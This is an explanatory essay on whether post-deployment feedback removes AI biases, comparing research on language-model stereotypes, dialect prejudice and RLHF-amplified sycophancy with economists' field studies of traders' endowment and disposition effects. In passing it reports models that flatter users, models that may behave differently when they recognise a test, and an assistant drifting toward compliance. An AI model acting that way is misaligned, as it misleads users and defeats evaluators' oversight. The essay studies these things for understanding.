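# Does experience after deployment remove the biases that training gave AI systems?

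## What the question asks and how a released system can learn

AI systems such as chatbots, shopping assistants and coding tools get their behaviour from training on large collections of text and other data. Training also leaves them with systematic errors. Some resemble the cognitive biases that psychologists find in people. Others are prejudices about social groups, or habits such as agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed. Once a company releases a system, many of its uses have results that people can see, such as whether a program crashes or a customer returns a purchase. Experience of this sort might correct the errors, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

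### What counts as a bias

In statistics, a bias is an error that goes in the same direction each time. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes bias from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. A kitchen scale has a bias if it always reads 20 grams too high, but only random error if its high and low readings cancel out over time. If J is a judgment and S is what the standard requires, the bias is the average of J − S over many cases, and the random error is the scatter around that average. For choices, one compares how often the system picks an option with how often it would pick it if it met the standard.

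In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, so anyone who calls something biased has to state the standard. For a coin, the standard is a fair coin, and for a referee, it is impartiality. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this account is too broad. A referee who misunderstands one rule might get the same call wrong every time, equally often against both teams. The errors are systematic, but most people would call this referee incompetent rather than biased.

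That seems right about the everyday word, but the wide sense is more useful for asking what feedback does to a system, because a consistent mistake needs correcting whether or not it favours anybody. A bias in this sense is a systematic deviation of a system's judgments or actions from a stated standard.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show a cognitive bias when they answer multiple-choice questions. Their answers shift systematically when the options are reordered, although order should make no difference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) traces this effect through earlier research. A hiring system would show a social bias if it ranked the same application lower under a name that suggests a different ethnic group, because equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. Schwartz and colleagues list hiring, health care and criminal justice among the fields where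 biased AI has done harm. A chatbot shows a behavioural bias if it praises an essay more warmly once the user claims to have written it, since the quality of the essay has not changed.

### How training sets the weights, and what happens to them afterwards

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that gives the connection's strength, and training sets these weights.

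Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and shifts the weights slightly to make it more probable next time. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

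Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, which the developer chooses to shape how the model behaves. The examples might be questions with good answers, or X-ray images for a model meant to help radiologists.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and needs no examples to copy. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

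Then the developer freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. Deployment is the period of real use that follows. Because the weights are frozen, models in ordinary use learn nothing from their conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses how easy this is to overlook. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes none of its weights. If ten thousand customers return the same face cream, the model that recommended it still uses the same weights for its next recommendation.

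Developers have reasons not to update a released model constantly. *Memento-Skills* (2026) cites the cost and complexity of doing so. New learning can also overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's reaction.

The weights do change when the developer trains the model again. A company may gather reactions for months, fine-tune a new version, test it and swap it in. The cycle can also be much shorter. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a retrained model as often as every five hours. Repeatedly updating a model on new data, without starting again from scratch, is called continual learning. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,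 said in January 2026 that Google was exploring models that keep learning after their training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

In an experiment reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with access to its own weights and to graded answers edited some of those weights itself and became more accurate. It did this in a special session with tools for the purpose, and a model has no such access in ordinary use.

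### Three routes for feedback

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), where π is the probabilities of the model's possible next actions, θ is its weights, and c is its context, the text it has in front of it when it answers. If the design of the network is fixed, experience can change later behaviour only by changing c or θ. Text can enter the context in two ways, so in practice there are three routes.

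The quickest way for a released system to learn is from the current context. If a customer writes that the last suggestion was too expensive, the complaint becomes part of the text, and the system takes account of it in its next answer. This needs no training, but the effect ends with the conversation. The context also has limited room, which old and new experience must share.

Agent memory brings information from earlier sessions into the context. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, with tools such as a browser or a file store. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets the company's Claude models create, read, change and delete files that persist between conversations. The model's weights don't change, so a note affects behaviour only when the agent reads it back into its context, and only as far as the model makes good use of it. One advantage is that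 a person can delete a bad note.

New training changes the weights, so the lesson takes up no room in the context and can reach every user of the new version. But Mirtaheri and colleagues note that updates are expensive, and that an update that helps with some tasks can hurt performance on others. Lessons are also hard to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

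### One recommendation, followed through the loop

Some AI shopping assistants, for example, favour familiar brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten products that were identical except for their brand names, of which one was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand every time. A reasonable standard is that products which meet the request equally well should have equal chances of being recommended, so the real brand should have been chosen about one time in ten.

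Between one such recommendation and the next, feedback has to pass through five steps.

1. The system decides. A customer asks for a good face cream. Ten creams fit the request equally well, and the assistant recommends the famous one.

2. An outcome follows. The outcome is what actually results from the decision, whether or not anyone observes it. The cream arrives, and over six weeks the customer's skin improves a little or stays as it was. Nine other sellers have made no sale.

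3. Someone or something observes part of the outcome. The shop's records show a purchase and no return. They hold nothing about the customer's skin, and no record could show how an unknown cream would have done on the same face. Feedback is the information about the outcome that reaches the learner, and it may be partial, late or wrong. A complaint in week six is late. A return because the parcel leaked is misleading if the shop's software takes it as a verdict on the recommendation.

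4. Someone or something judges what came through. The customer clicks a thumbs-up, or a program counts every purchase that nobody sends back as a success. Both are proxy rewards, measurable scores that stand in for what is really wanted. By either score the recommendation did well.

5. The judgment changes later behaviour, or fails to. If the customer asks for smaller brands, the current context carries that wish to the end of the conversation. A note in agent memory can carry it to the same customer's next visit. For anyone else to benefit, the developer has to collect the judgments of many customers and train the model again, and if most of those judgments are thumbs-up for famous creams, training will push towards more of the same.

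The fourth step has a problem that better records of a single sale would not solve. A fair assistant would also recommend the famous cream one time in ten, so a customer who receives it cannot tell from that one purchase whether the assistant is biased. The bias shows only when someone compares many decisions of the same kind. An assistant that chose evenly among ten equal products would pick the famous one five times in a row only once in 100,000 tries. The developer may have the records for such a comparison, but someone has to make it, and a satisfaction score does not include it.

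### Four results that are easy to confuse

If the shop feeds its experience back to the assistant and the figures change, several different things may have happened. The numbers in this table are invented and assume ten equally good products in each category, so the famous brand's fair share is again 10%.

| | Famous brand's share, face creams (tested) | Famous brand's share, batteries (untested) | Share of all requests with a satisfactory result |
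|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| The bias is gone | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| The bias is hidden in the tested situations only | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Task performance rose while the bias stayed | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| The bias grew | 80% | 80% | 75% |

A developer who tests an assistant only on face creams cannot tell whether a bias is gone or has only stopped showing up on face creams. The same problem arises if the assistant behaves differently when it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The results also depend on which products the developer compares. In Chu and Hou's experiments, the assistant chose the unknown brand most of the time when that brand had even a slight advantage in rating, price or number of reviews. A developer who compared only unequal products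 would therefore miss that the assistant always chose the known brand when the products were otherwise equal.

Better task performance is probably the easiest result to mistake for the removal of bias. A shopping assistant may learn to respect budgets and read ingredient lists, so that customers are happier and returns fall, yet still pick the famous brand every time it chooses among ten products that would all satisfy the customer. The success rate cannot reveal this bias, because any of the ten would count as a success, but the other nine sellers lose the sale.

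Much of the research on learning after release measures success at tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues score the share of tasks an agent completes, and Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) do the same with text-based games in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also counts tasks solved, by an agent whose weights stay frozen. Results like these can show that a system got better at its job, but finding out whether it lost a particular bias requires measuring that bias separately.

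A bias can also grow while performance improves, as in the last row. If famous creams make up most sales, they will also make up most of the successes in the training data, and a new version trained on that data may favour the famous brand more than the old one did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a behavioural example, a thought experiment in which a coding assistant keeps updating on whatever satisfies its users. Users who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the assistant becomes more willing to comply with requests from anyone, even though nobody has attacked it.

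Telling these results apart requires testing the bias directly before and after the feedback. One good method is to swap the names and keep everything else the same, as *Source Preference in the Wild* does with the sources of search results. Ideally, the test also includes products that were not part of the feedback and takes place under conditions that look like ordinary use.

### Why evidence on people comes in

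Many people have years of experience making decisions with their own money and living with the results, which AI systems mostly lack. Economists have studied some of these people, mainly traders, and found that market experience cured certain biases but not others. The comparison with AI is weakest at the last step of the loop, where results change the decision-maker. As Fan and colleagues remark, the brain that does a person's work also changes with each success and failure, while a released model changes only when its developer updates it. The earlier steps are more alike. Traders and AI systems both learn little from outcomes that nobody observes, and a judge who rewards the wrong thing can mislead both.

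## Where trained biases come from

Biases can enter a model at every stage of training. Pretraining teaches it the patterns in human writing, including prejudices and errors of reasoning. Fine-tuning adds the habits of whoever wrote the examples, and reinforcement learning adds whatever behaviour is rewarded. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, identifies the design of the network as another source, because it can make a model sensitive to the order of options regardless of the text it learned from. The stage at which a bias enters matters for correcting it, because each later stage starts from the weights that earlier stages produced and usually has far less data to change them with.

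### Prejudice learned from text

A model that learns to predict text also learns which words tend to occur together, such as a nationality and "lazy" if writers often pair them. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to a sentence about Italy being full of lazy people than to the same sentence with "diligent". They ran tests of this kind on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then changed the overall score little. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the biggest commercial systems.

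Cleaning the training text can have mixed effects on bias. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit posts. Leaving the posts out brought the gender scores closer to even on two tests, but it moved the race scores on those tests in opposite directions.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, looked for prejudice that a model would not express openly. They put each of 260 statements into four versions with the same meaning: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Each version went into a prompt about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They then measured the probability that ten open models gave to adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of the speaker. Since the meaning is the same, the dialect should not change these probabilities.

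Dialect changed how probable the models made negative adjectives, and in much the same way across models. For African American Vernacular English, nine of the ten models made negative adjectives more probable in the neighbour setting, and all ten did in the roommate setting. For Nigerian Pidgin, nine did so in the tenant setting, where a negative adjective became about 20% more probable on average. For Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, only three models did so in the tenant setting, and none did in the neighbour or roommate settings.

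The agreement among the models is more impressive than the size of the effects. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with a trivial contrast, between a person who likes red and one who likes blue, the word probabilities also changed. The dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of this contrast. Pidgin also raised the probabilities of opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" together, which looks more like confusion over unfamiliar text than like a stereotype. Nor does a change in a word's probability show that a model would make a different decision about a tenant. Abdullah and Orji attribute the bias to pretraining, which fits Yahia and colleagues' results, but Abdullah and Orji did not compare models before and after fine-tuning.

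Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback taught models to hide open racism but left their prejudice against African American English in place. The prejudice may have remained because raters can mark down only what they see in an answer.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines which stage of training cognitive biases come from. It measures 32 of them, including loss aversion, stereotyping and the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it). Most of the tests compare answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, a manager decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a purpose, and one version first asks whether the share will be more than 74%, a number that should not affect the answer. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score is positive if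 the answers shift the way people's typically do, and zero if there is no systematic shift.

Itzhak and colleagues chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different collections of examples. OLMo's developers used Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5's used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each collection separately, and ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should end up with similar biases. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same pretrained base should.

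The framing effect gives an unusually clear picture. A model shows it when it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The results here depended heavily on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the data. Other biases followed this pattern much less closely. On the endowment effect, the three T5 models fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51, though all three got 51% on a test of general knowledge. Chance alone can apparently reverse a measured bias without changing a model's general ability. So a developer who retrains a model on feedback once and finds a bias gone can't be sure that the feedback removed it.

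To compare models' overall patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model's scores as a vector of 32 numbers and measured the distances between the vectors. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. Fine-tuning data barely separated the models, with average distances of 1.24 for the same data and 1.28 for different data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart, was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same order, with silhouette scores of 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for fine-tuning data.

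So pretraining mattered more than the choice between these collections, but a silhouette score of 0.1 is low, and the groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from their pretraining text. The word "planted" also needs qualifying. Itzhak and colleagues report three bias measures before and after the original fine-tuning. The scores were close to zero before it, between −0.03 and 0.09, and ranged from −0.32 to 0.53 afterwards. The researchers explain this as a latent tendency that pretraining leaves and fine-tuning brings out.

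### What later training can still correct

If this is right, ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a cognitive bias by accident. Later training may still be able to remove one on purpose. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to correct biases, and the controlled experiment used no reinforcement learning.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tried to correct a model's tendency to repeat one answer when many would be valid. Asked for a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned version of the open model Olmo 3 returned "Monarch" 30 times out of 30, and in 93% of cases when the question was set in various everyday situations. They call a bias that persists after such rewording deep. The model's preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, because it fell from 73% of cases to 13% after rewording.

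Across 4,442 questions, the pretrained model had a deep bias on 9.8% and the final version on 12.6%. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most of the deep bias was therefore present after pretraining, and the later stages added mainly shallow biases. Vo and colleagues rarely found training examples that could explain a bias, but for the number 42 they found a plausible one, a fine-tuning example in which a user asks for a random number and the answer is 42.

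They then trained the fine-tuned model further on 60 of the questions, each paired with many different valid answers. Over the whole set, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because they fell by fewer percentage points. But both fell by about two fifths of their starting level. The difference is clearer for an instruction in the context to give more varied answers, which cut deep biases by 15% and shallow ones by 23%.

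Later training can correct a bias that dates from pretraining, although a prejudice may be harder to remove than a harmless preference for Monarchs. The correction was possible because somebody knew about the bias and wrote examples against it, which customers using a product don't normally do.

### How raters teach a model to agree

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, enters a model more directly. When the reward comes from human raters, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers the raters will prefer, and uses its score r as the reward. The usual formula sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B equal to 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

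*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a small gap like this into a strong habit. In the idealised case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training, and only agreement affects the reward. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5<sup>β</sup>, so the model then agrees 39% of the time if β = 1 and 76% of the time if β = 5.

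*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people prefer the more agreeable answer in three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on false or unfounded moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in a collection from paid annotators in five countries, who slightly more often preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether feedback teaches flattery seems to depend a lot on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

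Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained under rules that stressed such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% under rules that stressed the opposite. The effect is modest, considering that the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. A reward model can also have its own biases, since developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces such biases to the pretrained model.

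Early studies disagreed about whether human feedback caused sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, while Sharma and colleagues blamed raters' preferences in 2023. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two studies measured different behaviours. In 13 checkpoints from five model families, even the pretrained models leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects came mostly from later training. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models usually kept their answer, while the released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly.

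Other results don't fit this division neatly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow suggestions of this sort. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints and found that most already gave way to objections before fine-tuning. Their method may explain part of the difference. They used moral questions and wrote the model's first answer themselves, and a model may abandon an answer more readily if it didn't produce that answer. They also found that later training largely determines which questions a model gives way on. Two models that give way equally often on average can therefore fail on different questions, and a short test may miss either model's failures.

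Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, the newest being Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% of answers. The average was 34.2% when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Some developers have evidently brought the rate close to zero on this test, but an update can also make a model more sycophantic, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

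### When feedback punishes a bias

The effect of feedback on a bias depends on whether biased answers earn a lower or a higher reward than the alternatives, so knowing where the bias came from is not enough to predict the effect. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training changes the model only slightly, the change in how often a behaviour occurs is approximately β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, where β is the strength of the training. If the behaviour tends to come with low rewards, the covariance is negative and the behaviour becomes rarer.

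Training on rewards discourages biases that lower the reward and strengthens those that raise it. Suppose a coding assistant habitually picks an outdated function because its pretraining data contained a lot of old code. If the function makes programs fail their tests, training on test results will discourage the habit. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will increase it. Many biases don't affect the reward, such as a preference for one of ten equally good face creams. A tenant-screening tool could reject good applicants because of their dialect for years without being penalized, if its score counts only whether accepted tenants pay their rent.

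Feedback can discourage a bias in one job and reward it in another. For example, a model that accepts a programmer's wrong explanation of a bug will produce code that fails, but one that accepts a poet's high opinion of a poem will probably please the poet. Feedback from programming might therefore reduce sycophancy in programming but leave it unchanged, or even strengthen it, in other work.

Even a bias that lowers the reward may survive if the model never does anything else. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a behaviour includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the behaviour occurs before the training. The models in Chu and Hou's experiments recommended the real brand every time, so p was 1 and the factor was zero. Training can't reward a better choice unless something makes the model try another brand.

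## Field experiments in which experience reduced a bias

A bias can keep people from the experience that might correct it, as happens with a shopping model that never tries a second brand. Someone who dislikes parting with possessions will rarely trade, and so has few chances to discover that trading does no harm. This reluctance to trade is the usual sign of the endowment effect, and studies that tried to reduce that effect provide the best evidence that experience can correct a bias.

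### The exchange test

The economist Jack Knetsch published the standard test of the endowment effect in 1989. He gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered everyone a swap. In the mug group, 89% kept the mug, and in the chocolate group, 90% kept the chocolate. There was no reason for the two groups to have such different tastes. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* (Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer, 2017) reports that most people also choose not to swap in later variants of the test.

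Half of the participants should swap the item they were given, whatever share of them prefers the mug. Suppose that share is q, and the experimenter gives mugs to a random half of the participants and chocolate to the rest. The share q of chocolate holders who prefer the mug should swap, as should the share 1 − q of mug holders who prefer chocolate. The overall rate should therefore be ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. The experimenter can measure the bias as the shortfall from 50% without knowing what any one person prefers.

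The goods should still be of similar value, because almost anyone would trade a pencil for a bicycle, even if they were attached to the pencil. The test can't identify which individuals are biased. A group whose members each tossed a coin to decide whether to swap would also score 50%, so a perfect score doesn't prove that people chose well.

Economists have argued over whether the endowment effect is real or a product of how laboratories test for it. Plott and Zeiler argued that it comes from the laboratory procedures, but *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reported a failure to replicate their result. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) then tested the effect in people's homes. Interviewers gave German households either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at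 the end of the interview. In about 2,800 decisions, 32% of people swapped. The interviewers followed the procedures that Plott and Zeiler recommend and made each exchange on the spot, so inconvenience can hardly explain why so few people swapped.

Repetition alone does not seem to remove the endowment effect either. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs and similar goods to half the participants in laboratory markets. Owners kept asking for much more than buyers would pay, even when participants had opportunities to learn.

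### Dealers, collectors and the problem of selection

In a study published in 2003, the economist John List ran the exchange test at a sports-card show with 148 people, half of them dealers and half ordinary visitors. Each person received either a ticket stub from a Kansas City Royals baseball game or a souvenir certificate for filling in a survey, and could then swap it for the other item. List chose items that people at the show did not normally trade, so that nobody had a market price to go by.

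About 45% of the dealers swapped, close to the standard of 50%, compared with about 23% of the visitors. The visitors who traded most behaved much like dealers, while the least experienced swapped about as rarely as Knetsch's participants. List found a similar pattern among people who collect and trade pins.

Years of trading may have changed the dealers, or perhaps people who hate parting with things don't become dealers. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, describe a market as both a catalyst for rationality and a filter of irrationality, and comparing dealers with visitors cannot separate the two effects. Suppose 20 of 100 new collectors part with things easily and 80 do not. If 70 of the 80 give up the hobby within a year, two thirds of the remaining 30 part with things easily, though nobody has changed. The same can happen with AI. If a company tries out ten versions of an assistant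 and withdraws the nine most biased, its customers get a less biased product even though no version has learned anything from use.

To separate learning from selection, List returned to one of the markets about a year later and retested some of the same collectors. Those who had increased their trading were more likely to swap than before. Comparing collectors with their own past removes any fixed difference between those who trade and those who don't. But the collectors chose how much to trade, and someone who had become less attached to possessions for another reason would both trade more and swap more.

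Some evidence suggests that a readiness to part with things precedes trading experience. The Germans who swapped their towel or notebook were more likely to own shares and to move house within the country a year later. Having the item for five minutes cannot have caused these differences. *An Endowment Effect Study in the European Union Emission Trading Market* also reports a weaker effect among more experienced traders of carbon allowances, but it too is observational and infers what traders were willing to pay from their previous transactions.

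### Experience assigned at random

The obvious remedy is to decide by chance who gets experience, as List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, went on to do. In September 2007 he approached visitors entering a sports-card show near Chicago, and kept 60 who made no trades in a typical month and promised to come back. After a first exchange test, he gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia. He also gave them a lottery ticket for every trade they went on to make with the local dealers, with a prize of $500. He had asked the dealers beforehand which items would interest them. The control group received no gifts and no tickets for trading. List repeated the test with new goods in December and February, and these are the shares of people who swapped:

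| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10.0% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| Control group | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

Only two people dropped out completely, so selection can't explain a difference of this size. The difference is uncertain, though, because each group had only 29 people by February. A 95% confidence interval for the February gap of 34.5 percentage points runs from about 11 to 58. Even that range is a little too narrow, because List assigned people to groups by the hour they came to his table, and friends who arrive together may be alike. The 55.2% that he describes as over-trading is 16 swaps out of 29, which is well within what chance would produce at a true rate of 50%.

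List also raises the more serious worry that people rewarded for trading over several months may think the experimenter wants them to trade, and do so in the test to please him. The tickets also rewarded bad trades as much as good ones. The experiment is good evidence that encouraged practice made people more willing to swap, but weaker evidence that ordinary market experience would have done so.

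The University of Chicago's *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (2016) describes a related experiment, in which novices received incentives to trade on eBay for two months. Afterwards, selling produced less activity in a brain area that researchers often link with pain and negative emotions. The researchers attribute this to practice making selling less painful. That is plausible, although the area is also active during many tasks unrelated to selling.

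The main evidence against List's results comes from India. When investors there apply for more shares in a company's first public offering than are available, a lottery often decides who gets any. Losers get their money back and can buy the same shares once trading begins, so winners and losers should soon be about equally likely to hold them. *Endowment Effects in the Field* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2017) followed 1.5 million such investors. At the end of the month after the shares began trading, 62.4% of winners held them, compared with 1% of losers.

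Experience narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings, winners still held 27% of their allotments at the end of the month, compared with 7% for losers. Shares were allotted at random, but investors chose how many offerings to apply for, so selection could account for part of the narrowing. General trading experience did not close the gap either. Among investors who had made more than 30 trades a month, winners were still about 30 percentage points more likely than losers to hold the shares.

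### Making people trade

In 2010, Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard proposed an explanation for why so much experience seems necessary. People may keep what they have because they are unsure which good they prefer (choice uncertainty) or because they are unsure about trading itself (trade uncertainty). For example, they may not know whether the other party will cheat them or whether they will regret the exchange. Engelmann and Hollard, who named both kinds of uncertainty, suspected that trade uncertainty mattered more.

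In one laboratory experiment, participants first completed practice rounds with various goods. One group could choose whether to trade, while the other had to give up what it had received. Everyone then took an ordinary exchange test with optional trading. The group that had chosen freely still traded too seldom, but the bias disappeared in the group that had been forced to trade. Since both groups had practised with goods, better knowledge of their own tastes is unlikely to explain the difference.

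If this is right, most people in List's markets had been avoiding the trading that would have taught them. A visitor who is nervous about trading walks past the dealers' tables and comes back the next year just as nervous. The number of trades people make would then matter much more than their years at the market. This would also explain why List's lottery tickets worked. List notes that his collectors needed more experience than Engelmann and Hollard's participants did. He suggests that people may pay more attention to a task in a laboratory than to the same task among the distractions of a real market.

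Compulsory trading may instead work by changing what people expect to keep. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory holds that people feel a loss when they end up with less than they expected, so someone who expects to hand over the mug should not mind losing it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested this by varying the probability that participants would have to exchange their item. A higher probability should have made them more willing to trade, but it did not. Fehr and Kübler told half of their households about the swap as soon as they received the towel or notebook, and that made no difference either. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* later argued that such tests failed because they assumed that everyone dislikes losses more than they like gains. People with the reverse preference should react to the same expectation in the opposite way. When the researchers allowed for this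 difference, the theory's main predictions held up in an experiment and an exact replication. Expectations may therefore explain part of the success of compulsory trading, at least for some people.

### Selling shares at a loss and at a gain

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. The price an investor paid has no bearing on whether a share is worth keeping, unless it affects their tax. *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?* (Feng and Seasholes, 2005) examined this bias in the records of 1,511 Chinese investors in 1999 and 2000. China did not tax gains on shares, and each investor could have only one account, so the records covered every share purchase from the first.

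In an observational study, Feng and Seasholes estimated how likely an investor was to sell a share on any given day, accounting for how long the investor had held it. They compared this likelihood on days when the share was below its purchase price with the likelihood on other days, and did the same for days when it was above. They expressed each comparison as a ratio, with 1 meaning that the purchase price made no difference.

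| Investor's experience | Likelihood of selling at a loss | Likelihood of selling at a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th trade | 0.48 | 4.89 |
| 16th to 20th trade | 0.62 | 4.73 |
| 41st trade onwards | 0.86 | 3.70 |

Beginners were about half as likely to sell a share on a day when it stood at a loss as on other days. With experience, this ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.86, which closed 72% of the gap to 1, the value at which a loss makes no difference. The eagerness to sell at a gain fell by only 31% on the same measure.

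Feng and Seasholes then added what they call sophistication, which they judged by an investor's age and sex, how many ways of placing orders the investor had signed up for, and whether the investor had started with more than one stock. A sophisticated man of 30 was no longer reluctant to sell at a loss by his 16th trade. He was still 3.1 times as likely to sell at a gain, an excess 37% smaller than the average investor's. By their estimates, this falls to about 2.5 times after 40 trades, which is still large.

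The finding that the reluctance to sell at a loss disappears completely depends on which investor is used in the calculation. Men were more willing than women to sell at a loss, and the calculation uses a man and counts his sex as part of his sophistication. For a woman of the same age and habits, the ratio is about 0.79 at the 16th trade and reaches 1, meaning no reluctance remains, only after the 40th.

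Selection is a problem here too. Three quarters of the investors bought into 17 or fewer positions, so the figures for the 41st trade onwards come from an unusually active minority, who may have been less biased from the start. Seru, Shumway and Stoffman found in *Learning by Trading* (2010) that a substantial part of the apparent learning among individual investors came from poor performers quitting, and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how fast people improve.

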